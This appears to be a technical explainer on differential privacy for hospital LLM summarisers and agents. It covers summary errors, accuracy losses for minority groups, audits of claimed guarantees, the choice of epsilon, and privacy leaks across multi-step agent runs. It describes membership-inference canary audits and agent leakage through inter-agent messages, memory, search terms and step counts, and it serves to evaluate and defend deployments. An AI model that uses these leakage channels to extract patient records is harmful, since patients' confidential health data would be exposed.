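Language-model summaries usually omit facts more often than they invent them. In Kahl and colleagues' study, doctors commenting on 147 summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens at once, which probably explains some of the gaps. But in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, the newer GPT-5.1 still averaged 1.45 omissions per ward-round record, compared with 0.68 for doctors, while the rates of invention were similar (0.24 and 0.28). *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch comparison of 292 pairs, also found the AI summaries less complete than the physicians' but about as correct.

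Most of these errors do little harm. Williams and colleagues had a doctor rate each GPT-4 error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the ratings averaged 0.57. In the Stanford pilot, doctors rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers thought it posed no risk.

Redacting notes before a model summarizes them can lead it to invent facts. In the most serious error in the emergency summaries, de-identification had removed part of a note, and GPT-4 filled the gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, but the patient had a migraine. Of the 48 inventions that reviewers classified, 15 were guesses at redacted text. The hospital's disguised notes could contain similar errors, so whoever checks them should look closely at every place where text was masked in the original.

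To test DP clinically, a hospital would fine-tune the same model twice on the same notes, once with DP and once without, and have both versions summarise the same new notes. Clinicians who didn't know which version produced each summary would count omissions and false statements, and rate the possible harm of each. If 20% of summaries contained a false statement without DP, the hospital would need about 290 summaries from each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30%. This is nearly three times the number in the Stanford and emergency studies.

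Reading that many full records is slow. *CARE* (2026) describes a way to reduce the work by flagging source sentences that a summary has probably missed, with a statistical limit on the average share of real omissions that go unflagged. For a themes report, the reviewers could instead list findings that occur in about 3, 30 and 300 notes and count how many from each list the report mentions.

### Accuracy for small groups and minority dialects

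Groups of patients, like drug reactions, can be rare in the data. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for such groups than for others. When a model classified tweets as positive or negative, accuracy fell more for people writing in African-American English. It also fell more for darker-skinned faces in image tests, for rare species, and, in a language model, for people with large vocabularies. Accuracy tended to fall most for classes the model already handled badly.

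Clipping and noise both contribute to the gap between groups. Clipping removes more from large gradients, which unusual text tends to produce. Noise more easily hides a small group's remaining influence because the group has few examples. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified network, where the gap depends on clipping, data imbalance and differences in the strength of each group's features.

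Group size doesn't always predict which group loses more accuracy under differential privacy. In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and 68 for an underrepresented one. But in another, men were the majority and still lost more accuracy than women. One possible reason, according to research that *Privacy at a Price* (2024) reviews, is that some groups have more borderline cases, where a little noise is enough to change the model's decision. *SoK* (2023), a survey of privacy and fairness, cites evidence of unequal losses even with a loose privacy guarantee (large ε) and with only slightly unbalanced data.

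The best-supported remedy in these reviews is PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes. Both reviews report that PATE leaves smaller accuracy gaps between groups than DP-SGD does, but doesn't eliminate them. PATE produces labels, not text. The voting methods for DP inference work similarly, but they may not treat groups more equally.

Another approach gives each group its own clipping limit, so a small group with large gradients can keep more of its influence. The curator then has to know who belongs to which group. The noise also has to be large enough for the highest limit, which can reduce accuracy for everyone.

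Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) does test language models, but its benchmarks measure stereotypes, not the accuracy of summaries of minority patients' notes. Summarisers may treat groups differently even without differential privacy. One doctor in Kahl and colleagues' study noticed that a summary had left out a premenstrual disorder despite changes to the patient's medication, and wondered whether the model was biased against women's symptoms.

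The hospital's test should therefore compare the versions with and without DP separately for each group it is concerned about. A random sample of 290 patients would include only about 29 from a group that makes up a tenth of the total, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The hospital would have to deliberately include extra patients from small groups.

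## How can a claimed guarantee be checked?

The hospital can find factual errors by reading the summaries, but it can't determine ε that way, because the guarantee is about the procedure that wrote them. It has to check the claim, the proof and the code. An attack on the finished system can then disprove the claim, but a failed attack doesn't prove it.

### What a complete claim states

For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 DP experts about what an organisation should disclose. The experts agreed that ε, δ and the unit of privacy are vital to disclose, but agreed much less about the normal ranges for some parameters. Incomplete claims can mislead specialists too. In one case, researchers thought that a data release gave weaker protection than it did because the description of its unit of privacy was confusing.

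The table lists six items that a privacy claim about a summariser needs. It gives them for the model from the earlier DP-SGD example and for PrivLLM-Guard, a system for writing and summarising clinical text (Alghamdi, 2026).

| Item | The hospital's fine-tuned model | PrivLLM-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | One note with its summary | One individual in the definition, one training sample in the method |
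| Neighbouring datasets | Add or remove one note | One individual's data differs; unclear whether by removal or replacement |
| ε and δ | 1.5 and 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 and 10⁻⁶ |
| Outputs covered | The trained model and everything it writes, but not the note in the prompt | Training and text generation; no number of summaries |
| Data treated as public | The base model's pre-training data | Missing |
| Cost of tuning | None, if staff choose the settings on artificial notes | Missing |

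The privacy loss from tuning is easy to forget. If the hospital trains ten versions at ε = 1 on the same notes and keeps the best one, its choice depends on all ten, and basic composition gives a total of ε = 10.

### PrivLLM-Guard

PrivLLM-Guard adds noise to gradients during training. When generating a summary, it also adds noise to the model's internal representation of the note, its attention scores and its choice of words. Alghamdi reports a ROUGE-L score of 92.3 for summaries at ε = 0.1. If the guarantee held, this result would fill a gap, since other studies of DP training don't include scores for summaries of clinical notes. It would also be extraordinary, because the best ROUGE-L score in the DP training studies described earlier was 37.4, even without DP, though on other kinds of text.

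Alghamdi claims protection for the input as well as the training data. If ε = 0.1 covered the whole note, the accuracy limit for single records would apply, and someone reading the summary could guess an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact correctly at most 52.5% of the time. But in one case study, the summary keeps a breast cancer patient's drug, treatment stage and HER2 status (a marker that guides treatment). No system can reliably keep such details at ε = 0.1, so the figure can't cover the note.

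A sensitivity also has to be a proven maximum, but Alghamdi lists the one for word choice as "empirically tuned per task". If the true value is ten times the tuned one, the true ε for that step is ten times larger. The noise on the note's representation has a standard deviation of 0.5. By the paper's formula, this gives ε = 0.1 only if the representations of any two notes lie within 0.01 of each other, and Alghamdi sets no such limit.

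The same formula gives a noise multiplier of 53 for training. With the paper's batch size of 16, the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient is 3.3 times the clipping length, about 800 times as much as in the hospital's example. Very long training could average out some of this noise, but near-perfect summaries would still be surprising. The program also resets the clipping length using the median length of the private gradients, and the formula for this step includes no noise.

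Even δ is too large. One of the datasets has 2.1 million documents, so 10⁻⁶ is about twice one over the number of records.

The attack results don't fit the claim either. Alghamdi reports that PrivLLM-Guard reduced membership-inference risk by 65.9% compared with the strongest rival, and that every system ran at ε = 0.1. But at that ε, the 52.5% limit would hold for all of them, so there would have been almost no risk to reduce.

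None of this proves that PrivLLM-Guard leaks records, but a hospital has no good reason to rely on the stated ε. The article doesn't link to any code that could show whether the guarantee holds.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

An audit measures leakage with records that the auditor has invented, called canaries.

1. The auditor writes the canaries and adds a random half of them to the training data.
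2. The hospital trains the model as usual.
3. The auditor scores every canary, for example by how much training raised the probability that the model gives to its text.
4. The auditor guesses that every canary above a certain score was in the training data, and counts the right and wrong guesses.

Rearranging DP's limit on membership inference gives a lower bound on ε from the attack's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

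ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If the auditor correctly identifies 40% of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then ε is at least ln 40, or about 3.7, assuming δ is negligible. A developer's claim of ε = 1 would therefore be false, because it allows a true positive rate of at most 2.7% when the false positive rate is 1%.

Sampling error weakens the conclusion. With 1,000 canaries in each half, the true rates could plausibly be 37% and 1.8%, so the auditor can claim only ε ≥ 3.0 with 95% confidence. With 100 in each half, the bound falls to 1.7. A small audit can't confirm a large ε, because even a perfect attack on 1,000 canaries in each half proves only that ε is at least 5.6.

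These figures assume independent trials, such as separate training runs, and a threshold that the auditor chose in advance. Retraining a language model thousands of times would cost too much, so auditors often plant all the canaries in one run and use statistical tests designed for a single run.

### Audits of models trained with DP

The choice of canaries can determine the result. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on emails from the energy company Enron. They used a Gemma model to write canaries that imitated Enron emails, setting a high temperature so that the text would be unusual but not, in most cases, complete gibberish. They planted 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000.

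In the DP test, each planted canary appeared once and the noise multiplier was 1/256, about a thousandth of the hospital's multiplier. Mitchell and colleagues measured privacy loss with Gaussian DP, which has one parameter, μ. Under μ-Gaussian DP, telling whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single number was drawn from. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are μ apart.

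At this noise level, one training step has a proven bound of μ = 256, and k steps have a bound of 256√k. Over 2,700 steps the bound is about 13,000, or 572 if each email is in only five batches. Both values are far too large to be a meaningful limit. The audit gave far smaller values. The researchers' threshold for concern was μ = 1.35, which corresponds to 75% true positives at 25% false positives, or ε = ln 3. Only the model-written canaries exceeded it, so an auditor who had used only random tokens, real emails and invented personal details would have missed the leak.

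Much of the gap between 13,000 and these measurements comes from different assumptions about the attacker. The proof covers the worst possible record and an attacker who sees every noisy update, while the audit's attacker sees only the finished model. The real risk to the most exposed email is somewhere between the proven limit and the measured values.

Audits also measure an ε below the proven limit when the guarantee is stronger. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports audits of a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the Enron emails at ε = 4 and ε = 8. The measured ε was mostly above 1 when training changed all the parameters, but not always with LoRA. Better canaries may narrow the gap between the measured and proven values. In tests on image models, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) obtained lower bounds several times higher than those in earlier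 work, though the improvement was less consistent at ε = 1.

If the hospital publishes artificial notes and keeps the model private, it can audit the notes instead. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 artificial emails and looked for traces of the canaries in that model. They found leaks that a simpler statistical test mostly missed, although attacks on the original model worked much better. The models were trained without DP.

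The hospital's canaries would be notes about invented patients, so staff could inspect them freely and repeat them to imitate copied paragraphs. The hospital should use them sparingly. Canaries replaced 6.4% of the training data in the main Enron experiments, which would be too much fictional data for training a clinical summariser.

### Errors in proofs and code

ADePT, a text-rewriting system published in 2021, lacked its claimed guarantee because its noise was set for the wrong sensitivity. ADePT turns a text into a list of numbers, clips the list to a straight-line length of at most C, adds Laplace noise and turns the result back into words. Its designers used a sensitivity of 2C, the greatest straight-line distance between two clipped lists. But Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the absolute changes in all the numbers, which can reach 2C√n for a list of n numbers.

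Ivan Habernal pointed out the error later that year. With 32 numbers, the true sensitivity is 5.7 times the assumed one, so a stated ε of 1 is really 5.7. With 1,024 numbers, the true ε is 32. The published accuracy scores therefore come from a system with much weaker privacy protection than its designers claimed.

Code can also draw batches differently from the way the proof assumes. If the hospital's program shuffles the notes and uses each one in exactly ten batches, ε is 4.5 instead of 1.5. Here, neighbouring datasets are those that differ by blanking out one note.

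Written descriptions don't always show what a program does. The pseudocode by Mitchell and colleagues adds noise after averaging the batch, but their formula adds it to the sum. With batches of about 880 emails, the protection from the same noise differs by a factor of about 880. Their reported μ matches the formula, but a reader needs the code to confirm that the program does too.

Rounding problems are harder to spot, and a canary audit of the finished text would probably never reveal them. Proofs assume exact numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the last digits of a noisy value can reveal the true value. For example, a certain result might be possible if 412 notes mention a fall but impossible if 413 do, so an attacker who sees it can rule out 413 whatever the stated ε. Drawing the noise in whole numbers avoids this problem for counts.

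In their 2023 draft guidelines, Near and colleagues compare implementing differential privacy to implementing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries where possible. If the hospital supplies the wrong sensitivity, a library can't correct it, so someone still has to check how much one patient can change each input.

### Which ε is acceptable?

NIST leaves much of this decision to the organisation. When the final guidelines came out in March 2025, NIST scientist Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness" and added that small groups may need more noise. The 2023 draft said that ε up to 1 gives strong protection in most cases and that the effect of larger values is less clear, although many real systems used values up to 20. A NIST blog post gives less strict thresholds. It describes values below 5 as conservative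 and reports that values from 5 to 20 also give robust protection in a variety of settings.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that machine learning already has enough guidance on choosing ε. But much of that guidance is informal. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a description of ε ≤ 10 as an "undocumented but still widely used goal".

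By itself, an ε near 8 is a weak guarantee. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* points out that even at ε = 7, an attacker's suspicion could rise from 10% to more than 99%.

However, a single pair of ε and δ can make a mechanism look much less private than it is. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates this with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and recommends reporting the Gaussian DP parameter μ instead. A Gaussian mechanism that just meets those values has μ = 1.67. The table compares how well an attacker could do under each description.

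| Membership inference attack | Limit from ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ | Limit from μ = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, starting from a 50% suspicion | 99.97% | 80% |
| Notes detected with 1% false alarms | nearly all | 25% |
| Notes detected with one false alarm in 100,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

The limits differ because ε has to cover rare, very revealing outputs, while μ also accounts for how rare they are. If a patient's note is in the data, there is still about a 3% chance that the output raises an observer's suspicion that it is there from 50% to above 99%.

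Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues extended this approach to other attacks in a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. They start from the full curve of true and false positive rates that a mechanism allows and calculate the maximum risk that an attacker singles out a person, infers an attribute or reconstructs a record. These are closer to the risks that health regulators ask about. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview published by the European health data project SYNTHIA, gives an example with Gaussian noise in which the usual conversion from ε put the maximum risk at 99% and the new method put it at 26%.

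The accuracy limit also depends on how hard the secret is to guess. Swanberg and colleagues extend the limit for single records to secrets whose possible values aren't equally likely, and to attacks on many people at once. When δ = 0, their limit for each person has the same form, but 1/p replaces the number of possible answers, where p is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without seeing the output.

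Suppose each of the hospital's 10,000 notes contains a random six-digit number, so p is one in a million. At ε = 8 the limit is 0.3% per patient, and an attacker who targets all 10,000 patients could recover about 30 numbers on average. At ε = 1 the average is at most 0.03. The proof requires the patients' secrets to be independent, so it doesn't cover details that relatives share or that staff copy between notes. For Gaussian mechanisms, Swanberg and colleagues obtain tighter limits than Kulynych's method.

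Longer secrets are even harder to guess, which helps explain why reconstruction attacks can fail when ε is large. According to Swanberg and colleagues, the best such attacks have failed against DP-SGD even at ε values from 100 to a billion. But one attack's failure is weak evidence that the next will fail, as the model-written canaries showed. The CLIOPATRA attack on Urania regained its full precision at ε = 50.

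An ε near 8 can therefore be useful protection against someone trying to extract a long passage from a note, but it protects much less well against someone trying to learn whether Mrs Okafor has sickle cell disease. That attacker is comparing two versions of her note, which amounts to replacing one note with another. If the hospital calculated μ = 1.67 for adding or removing a note, μ for a replacement can be twice as large, which would raise the limit on correct guesses from 80% to 95%.

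## Why are the guarantees hard to carry over to multi-step agents?

Each guarantee described so far covers one procedure, such as a training run or a single report. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking an action, such as a search or a message, and using the result to choose the next one, so it runs many procedures in a row.

Suppose the hospital sets up an agent to write a weekly safety report. The agent searches the discharge notes for signs of harm to patients, reads and summarises the notes it finds, and stores some findings for next week. It also asks a drug supplier's agent about a side effect, then emails the report to the regional health authority.

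| Step | What leaves the hospital | Guarantee that could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The search terms, if an outside company runs the search engine | A private relevance threshold, but only for the choice of notes |
| Read | The full notes, if an outside company runs the model | None |
| Summarise | Nothing, if the summary stays inside | DP inference, for the notes in the prompts |
| Store findings | The findings, if an outside company hosts the memory | Whatever covered the text that the agent stored |
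| Ask the supplier's agent | The question and any patient details in it | None, unless the agent writes the question from DP outputs alone |
| Send the report | The report | DP inference or private counts, if the agent used nothing else |

No row of the table covers an agent's whole run. Differential privacy limits what the trusted curator reveals, so for an agent the output to protect is the agent transcript, which is everything the agent emits that someone outside the curator can observe, including messages, tool calls, stored notes and the final report.

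### Leaks outside the final answer

A series of answers can reveal a secret even if each answer is harmless on its own. In *DP-MemView*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) give the example of a meal-planning app that questions a user's personal agent. The app can't read the agent's memory or ask whether the user has diabetes, but it can ask for dinner ideas every day and infer the diagnosis if the suggestions keep avoiding sugar. Kim and colleagues therefore define privacy for the full sequence of questions, answers and visible signals, such as a notice that the privacy budget has run out. They also assume that the app chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

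Agents expose more private information in their messages to each other than in their final answers. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, each of which included private details that the task didn't require. When several agents shared the work, these details appeared in 27% of final answers, 47% of shared memories and 69% of messages between agents. In about 42% of these runs, they appeared only in messages or memory, so checking only the final answers would have missed three in five of the leaking runs. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

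The models date from 2024, and newer ones may share less. El Yagoubi and colleagues also count a detail as leaked if one agent unnecessarily passes it to another in the same organisation. Under differential privacy, a message between agents is a release only if someone outside the curator can see it, as is clearly the case with the hospital's question to the drug supplier's agent.

Stored findings have a similar problem because they may include details the agent needed only briefly. *Purpose IR* (2026) describes a user who asks whether they have a meeting reminder. To answer yes or no, the agent may read a notification with a name, a phone number and an office address, and these can end up in its plans, summaries and memory. If the hospital's agent stores such details this week, next week's report may include them even if nobody reopens the original note.

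### The budget for 100 calls

Suppose the agent queries the notes 100 times in one run, and a DP mechanism protects each result at ε = 0.1 per note. As in the earlier example of 100 releases, the total privacy loss per note is ε = 10 by basic composition and about 5.8 by advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁶ (6.3 by the older formula).

Calls at ε = 0.1 are too noisy for a weekly report. If the 10,000 notes cover a year, the 412 that mention a fall amount to about 8 a week, and a noisy count can easily be wrong by 20 or 30. Zhang's *From One Query to Many* (2026) surveys systems that answer questions from private documents. Those with a guarantee per answer report an ε between 1 and 40. At ε = 5 per answer, 100 answers have a total ε of 500. Even the best possible general composition theorem lowers this total by less than 0.001, because advanced composition barely helps when each ε is large.

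Privacy loss can also accumulate across weekly runs. If each report uses only that week's new notes, each note affects one report and its total ε stays at 5.8. But if the agent searches the whole year's notes every week to look for trends, a note present all year is included in 52 runs. In zCDP terms, each run adds ρ = 0.5, so the year's total is ρ = 26, which converts to an ε of about 64.

### One unprotected quotation

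Suppose that 99 calls are private, but the agent copies a sentence from Mrs Okafor's note into the report because it describes a serious error clearly. If no other note contains that sentence, the chance that it appears is 1 with her note in the data and practically 0 without it. Multiplying 0 by e^ε still gives 0, so the definition holds only if δ is 1, and a guarantee with δ = 1 permits anything. The run as a whole therefore has no useful bound, even though the other 99 calls are private.

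Zhang makes the same argument about systems that show users their source documents. DP allows each identifiable document to appear with probability at most δ, so picking the displayed document at random doesn't solve the problem. An agent that quotes Mrs Okafor in one run in 1,000 has a δ of at least 0.001.

The quotation can also reveal something about other patients. If the agent always quotes the most striking case, a more striking note from someone else would have replaced hers. A reader who knows this rule can therefore infer that none of the other notes was more striking.

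### Looking at the records again

Post-processing a differentially private result uses no additional privacy budget only as long as it doesn't involve the raw data again, but agents are useful in large part because they can go back to that data. Suppose a noisy count shows that falls have risen, so the agent opens the notes about falls to find out why. Its decision to investigate uses no additional budget because it depends only on the noisy count. The agent's explanation, however, draws on the notes themselves, so it needs its own share of the budget.

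*ScoreShield* (2026) explains that adding noise to a search's relevance scores can be enough if the system releases only the list of results. If a model then reads the documents on that list and writes an answer, the answer needs separate protection.

An agent's searches also don't get the reduction in privacy loss that DP training gets from random batches. A search selects notes for their relevance, so a note about a fall will turn up whenever the agent searches for falls. Zhang points out that searching a random sample of the collection would restore the reduction, but the sample would probably miss the few documents needed to answer the question.

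### Search terms, retries and the number of steps

After reading Mrs Okafor's note, the agent might search a public medical website for "transfusion reaction sickle cell disease". The website's owner learns that a patient at the hospital probably has this combination, whatever the final report says.

The number of steps can be just as revealing. Suppose the agent opens notes one at a time until it finds a transfusion error, and only Mrs Okafor's note describes one. If hers is the 40th note, the agent stops after 40 reads. Without her note, it would read the whole collection. Anyone who sees the log, the computing bill or the time taken can tell the two cases apart.

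*Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a related leak in an agent service whose users share a spending limit. When the budget is tight, the service makes fewer tool calls for everyone. A malicious user who notices fewer calls than usual on their own questions can infer that someone else is using the service heavily.

An agent can safely decide when to stop if it bases the decision only on earlier DP outputs, since the decision is then post-processing. The hospital can still bound the total privacy loss in advance if it fixes the ε of each call and a maximum number of calls. A bound for 100 calls also covers an agent that stops after 60. The calculation is harder if the agent also chooses the ε of each call as it goes, because the usual advanced composition theorem assumes those values were set beforehand.

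Retries also add to the privacy loss, just as they do when a hospital trains several models and keeps the best. If an agent generates ten private summaries and sends one, all ten count. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to reduce this loss, in which the program decides at random when to stop trying and releases only the best summary. The total ε is then two or three times that of one attempt if each attempt has δ = 0, but with a positive δ the total δ can grow considerably. This reduction doesn't apply to an ordinary agent that retries until it produces an acceptable summary.

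Small mistakes in privacy accounting can be hard to detect. Kim and colleagues built a memory system with a limit of ε = 2 for each sensitive attribute of a user, then removed its safeguards one at a time. An attacker read 16 answers and tried to tell whether the user had the attribute. An attacker score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Version | Actual ε | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards in place | 2.0 | 0.49 |
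| Charges only one attribute when a memory reveals several | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| Keeps answering after the budget runs out | 5.33 | 0.60 |
| Always picks the highest-scoring option | No limit | 0.75 |

In the second row, the system's own records still showed an ε of 2.0. The attacker's score rose so little that the increase could have been due to chance, so an audit might well have missed the error. When the researchers instead exposed the system's top internal score and left the answers unchanged, an attacker using that number scored 0.976.

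### Guarantees in different units

The composition rules apply only to guarantees with the same unit of privacy, but an agent may use tools from several developers whose guarantees each have a different unit. The table shows what four such guarantees mean for a patient with five notes.

| Tool and its stated guarantee | Limit for the patient |
|---|---|
| Noisy count, ε = 0.1 per patient | 0.1 |
| Private answer, ε = 0.1 per note | 0.5 |
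| Word-by-word rewriting of all five notes, ε = 1 per word, 500 words each | 2,500 |
| Paraphrase by DP-Fusion, ε = 16 for marked spans | None, because the unmarked text has no protection |

The stated values add up to 17.2, but that sum isn't a guarantee for anything. To get a valid total, the hospital would have to convert every guarantee to the same unit, which the last tool makes impossible.

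Converting a reasonable per-document guarantee to a per-patient one can also make it useless. Zhang calculates that a guarantee of ε = 10 per document weakens to ε = 200 for a patient with 20 documents. With ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴ per document, even a patient with two documents has a δ of about 2.2, which is meaningless because it is above 1. These are general upper bounds, and a closer analysis of a particular mechanism may give tighter ones.

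The conversion requires knowing how many records each person has. Zhang notes that the studies in the survey don't report this. For example, two of them test their systems on a collection of patient-doctor conversations without reporting how many come from the same patient.

### One person in several sources

The hospital's agent could find a patient's fall described in a discharge note, a nurse's incident report, a pharmacy record and an email to the ward manager. If each source had its own guarantee of ε = 1 per patient, that patient's total ε would be 4. But the email may not include a patient number, and a baby's record may describe the mother's illness, so the hospital might not know which records to count toward each patient's total.

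Kim and colleagues' system is designed to protect facts rather than records, but it requires someone to list every stored item that could reveal a given fact, such as that a patient has diabetes. If the list leaves out an insulin prescription, the guarantee doesn't cover what that prescription reveals.

Separate requests can reveal more about the same measurement, even when they contain different numbers. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that sends a patient's measurements to outside services and adds fresh noise each time. If the agent sends a glucose level to two services, the privacy loss doubles. If it sends height to one and body mass index to another, both values reveal information about height. In the paper's simulations, an attacker who knew the statistics of the general population estimated a measurement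 with an average error of 10.2% after one request and 3.2% after 16.

Formulas can increase the privacy loss further. The researchers use a weaker form of DP in which the bound depends on how far apart two values are, and a formula such as 1/x can turn close values of x into results that are far apart. For x between 1 and 100, a noisy value of 1/x can reveal up to about 100 times as much about x as the stated ε suggests.

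### What the model reads and who runs it

When an agent uses a model trained with differential privacy, the guarantee covers only the training records. It doesn't cover the notes the agent reads while working, so the agent can still copy them into a message.

If an outside company runs the model, the company also receives the text of every note the agent opens. Lin and colleagues point out that this remains true when the hospital has adapted the model with a private prompt or private training, because the agent still sends each new question in raw form. According to Anshumaan and colleagues, an outside service may log the data it holds or share it with partners, hackers may steal it, and a court may order its disclosure. An agent that connects to a search engine, a translation service and a drug database sends data to those three services as well as to the model's provider.

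### Actions that need exact facts

Many actions require exact facts, whereas a report can still be useful if its counts are approximate. Suppose the agent discovers that Mrs Okafor's prescription is wrong and orders the correct dose of 5 mg. If doses range from 0 to 10 mg, the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1 must add noise with a scale of 10 mg to hide her dose. The noisy dose then has less than a 10% chance of being within 1 mg of the correct one.

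Clinical classifications are sensitive to much smaller amounts of noise. Anshumaan and colleagues tested eight formulas that doctors use to assess risks such as liver disease, each on measurements from 200 men. They divided each measurement's range into 1,000 values and set ε = 0.1 for each step between neighbouring values. Two measurements 1% of the range apart then have an ε of about 1, but measurements at opposite ends have an ε of about 100, which is a very weak guarantee by the usual standard. Even so, the average error in patients' risk categories was 15.7%, where 100% means moving every patient from one extreme category to the other. A better division of the same total privacy budget lowered the error to 7.0%.

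The agent therefore has to send the pharmacy the exact dose, and access rules rather than DP must determine who may see it. As with the doctor's summary, this is acceptable if the pharmacist is entitled to the information. But if anyone outside the hospital can see the order, such as a supplier that receives a copy, the order is part of the transcript they see, and DP cannot give a guarantee for it at any finite ε.

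### A study of agents working in sequence

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how secrets travel along a chain of agents. Agent i has a private secret Sᵢ. It receives the previous agent's output, adds its own work and passes on an output Oᵢ. The researchers measure the leakage of a chain of N agents as

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N),

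where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the final output reduces uncertainty about all the secrets together. It is 0 if the output reveals nothing. In the units used here, a secret with two equally likely values contains 0.69.

They assume that the secrets are independent and that agent i's output reveals at most εᵢ about its own secret. (This ε limits mutual information and isn't the ε of differential privacy.) They then prove that the total leakage is at most

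Σ 2^(N−i) × εᵢ.

An early agent's leakage adds the most to this bound because it doubles with every later agent. If five agents each have a limit of 0.1, the total is 3.1.

But the same assumptions give a much smaller bound. The final output reveals at most ε_N about the last agent's secret. It can't reveal more about the earlier secrets than the previous agent's output did, because the last agent learns about them only through that output. Repeating this argument back along the chain gives the sum of the εᵢ, which is 0.5 for the five agents. The published bound is correct, but the doubling comes from how the proof splits up the information and isn't evidence that agents amplify one another's leaks.

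The experiments used chains of two to five small Qwen and Llama models. The researchers compared ordinary training with training that penalises each agent for revealing its secret. The table shows the results for the larger Llama model on medical exam questions. Each cell lists ordinary training first and penalised training second. An attack counts as blocked if the attacker fails to infer the secret from an agent's output.

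| Agents | Average leakage per agent | Attacks blocked | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 / 0.06 | 42% / 81% | 95% / 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 33% / 78% | 93% / 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 26% / 74% | 90% / 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 / 0.14 | 21% / 70% | 87% / 81% |

The penalty reduced leakage by about 87% or more in every row, but it also lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Leakage rose with the number of agents, even though the fourth agent was assigned to remove private information and the fifth to check the result.

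Asif and Mohammadi Amiri regard this rise as support for their theorem, but the theorem is about what the final output reveals when each agent's own leakage stays within a fixed limit. The table instead shows each agent's own leakage, averaged over the chain. The test also used secrets such as representations of private prompts and internal routing information, not patients' records.

The accuracy figures are also puzzling. With five agents and ordinary training, the model reportedly answered 87% of questions correctly, but its average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 1.88, worse than the 1.61 a model would score by giving five possible answers an equal chance. The two figures might be compatible if the error covers more than the choice of answer, but they are a reason for caution.

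Mutual information is an average, so it is a weaker basis than differential privacy for a promise to patients. Suppose an agent correctly reveals whether a patient has a certain disease in 1% of cases and reveals nothing in the rest. If half of the patients have the disease, the mutual information is only 0.007 nats, but one patient in 100 has their disease status fully disclosed. Under differential privacy, δ would have to be at least 0.01, which any reviewer should reject. Mutual information also depends on how common each secret is, whereas the DP guarantee holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. A small ε with δ = 0 ensures that the output contains little information about any one record, but low mutual information doesn't ensure a small ε.

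The study also assumes that the attacker sees only the final output. This assumption would leave out the hospital agent's search terms, its stored findings and its question to the drug supplier.

### Accounting for a whole session

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, June 2026) surveys research on privacy in agents that work with data. It describes accounting for the privacy budget over a whole session, instead of for each query, as an open problem, and calls composition "the single most important technical gap" in the field.

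The guarantees are hard to carry over partly because an agent's safeguards differ in kind. Differential privacy has rules for adding up the ε of several DP releases. But the hospital's agent might also rely on an access rule that limits which notes it may open, encryption that hides its searches from the search company, and a filter that removes names from messages. An access rule, for example, has no ε to add to the total. Lahjouji and Colaco found no framework that combines such protections into one guarantee for the whole run.

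They rate differential privacy for agents as "emerging" and recommend information-flow control to builders who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. This technique attaches a label such as "confidential" to each piece of data, keeps the label on as the agent copies or combines the data, and blocks any message that would send it to the wrong recipient. In their comparison, it is the only safeguard that covers both leaks from combining several steps and inferences across a session. It could stop the agent from sending Mrs Okafor's diagnosis to the drug supplier, but it doesn't limit what an authorised recipient can infer from the report.

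There has been some progress since June. Kim and colleagues' August proof covers the full transcript of one memory system, but only under strict conditions. Lin and colleagues' survey of work up to 10 November still lists continual privacy accounting as a research priority.

Testing methods are no more advanced. Lahjouji and Colaco compared 13 sets of benchmarks and found none that tests an agent's use of a database, a document collection, tools, memory and messages under one privacy policy. The hospital's agent could pass a separate test of each part and still read a diagnosis in the database, store it in memory, and send it to the supplier's agent the following week.

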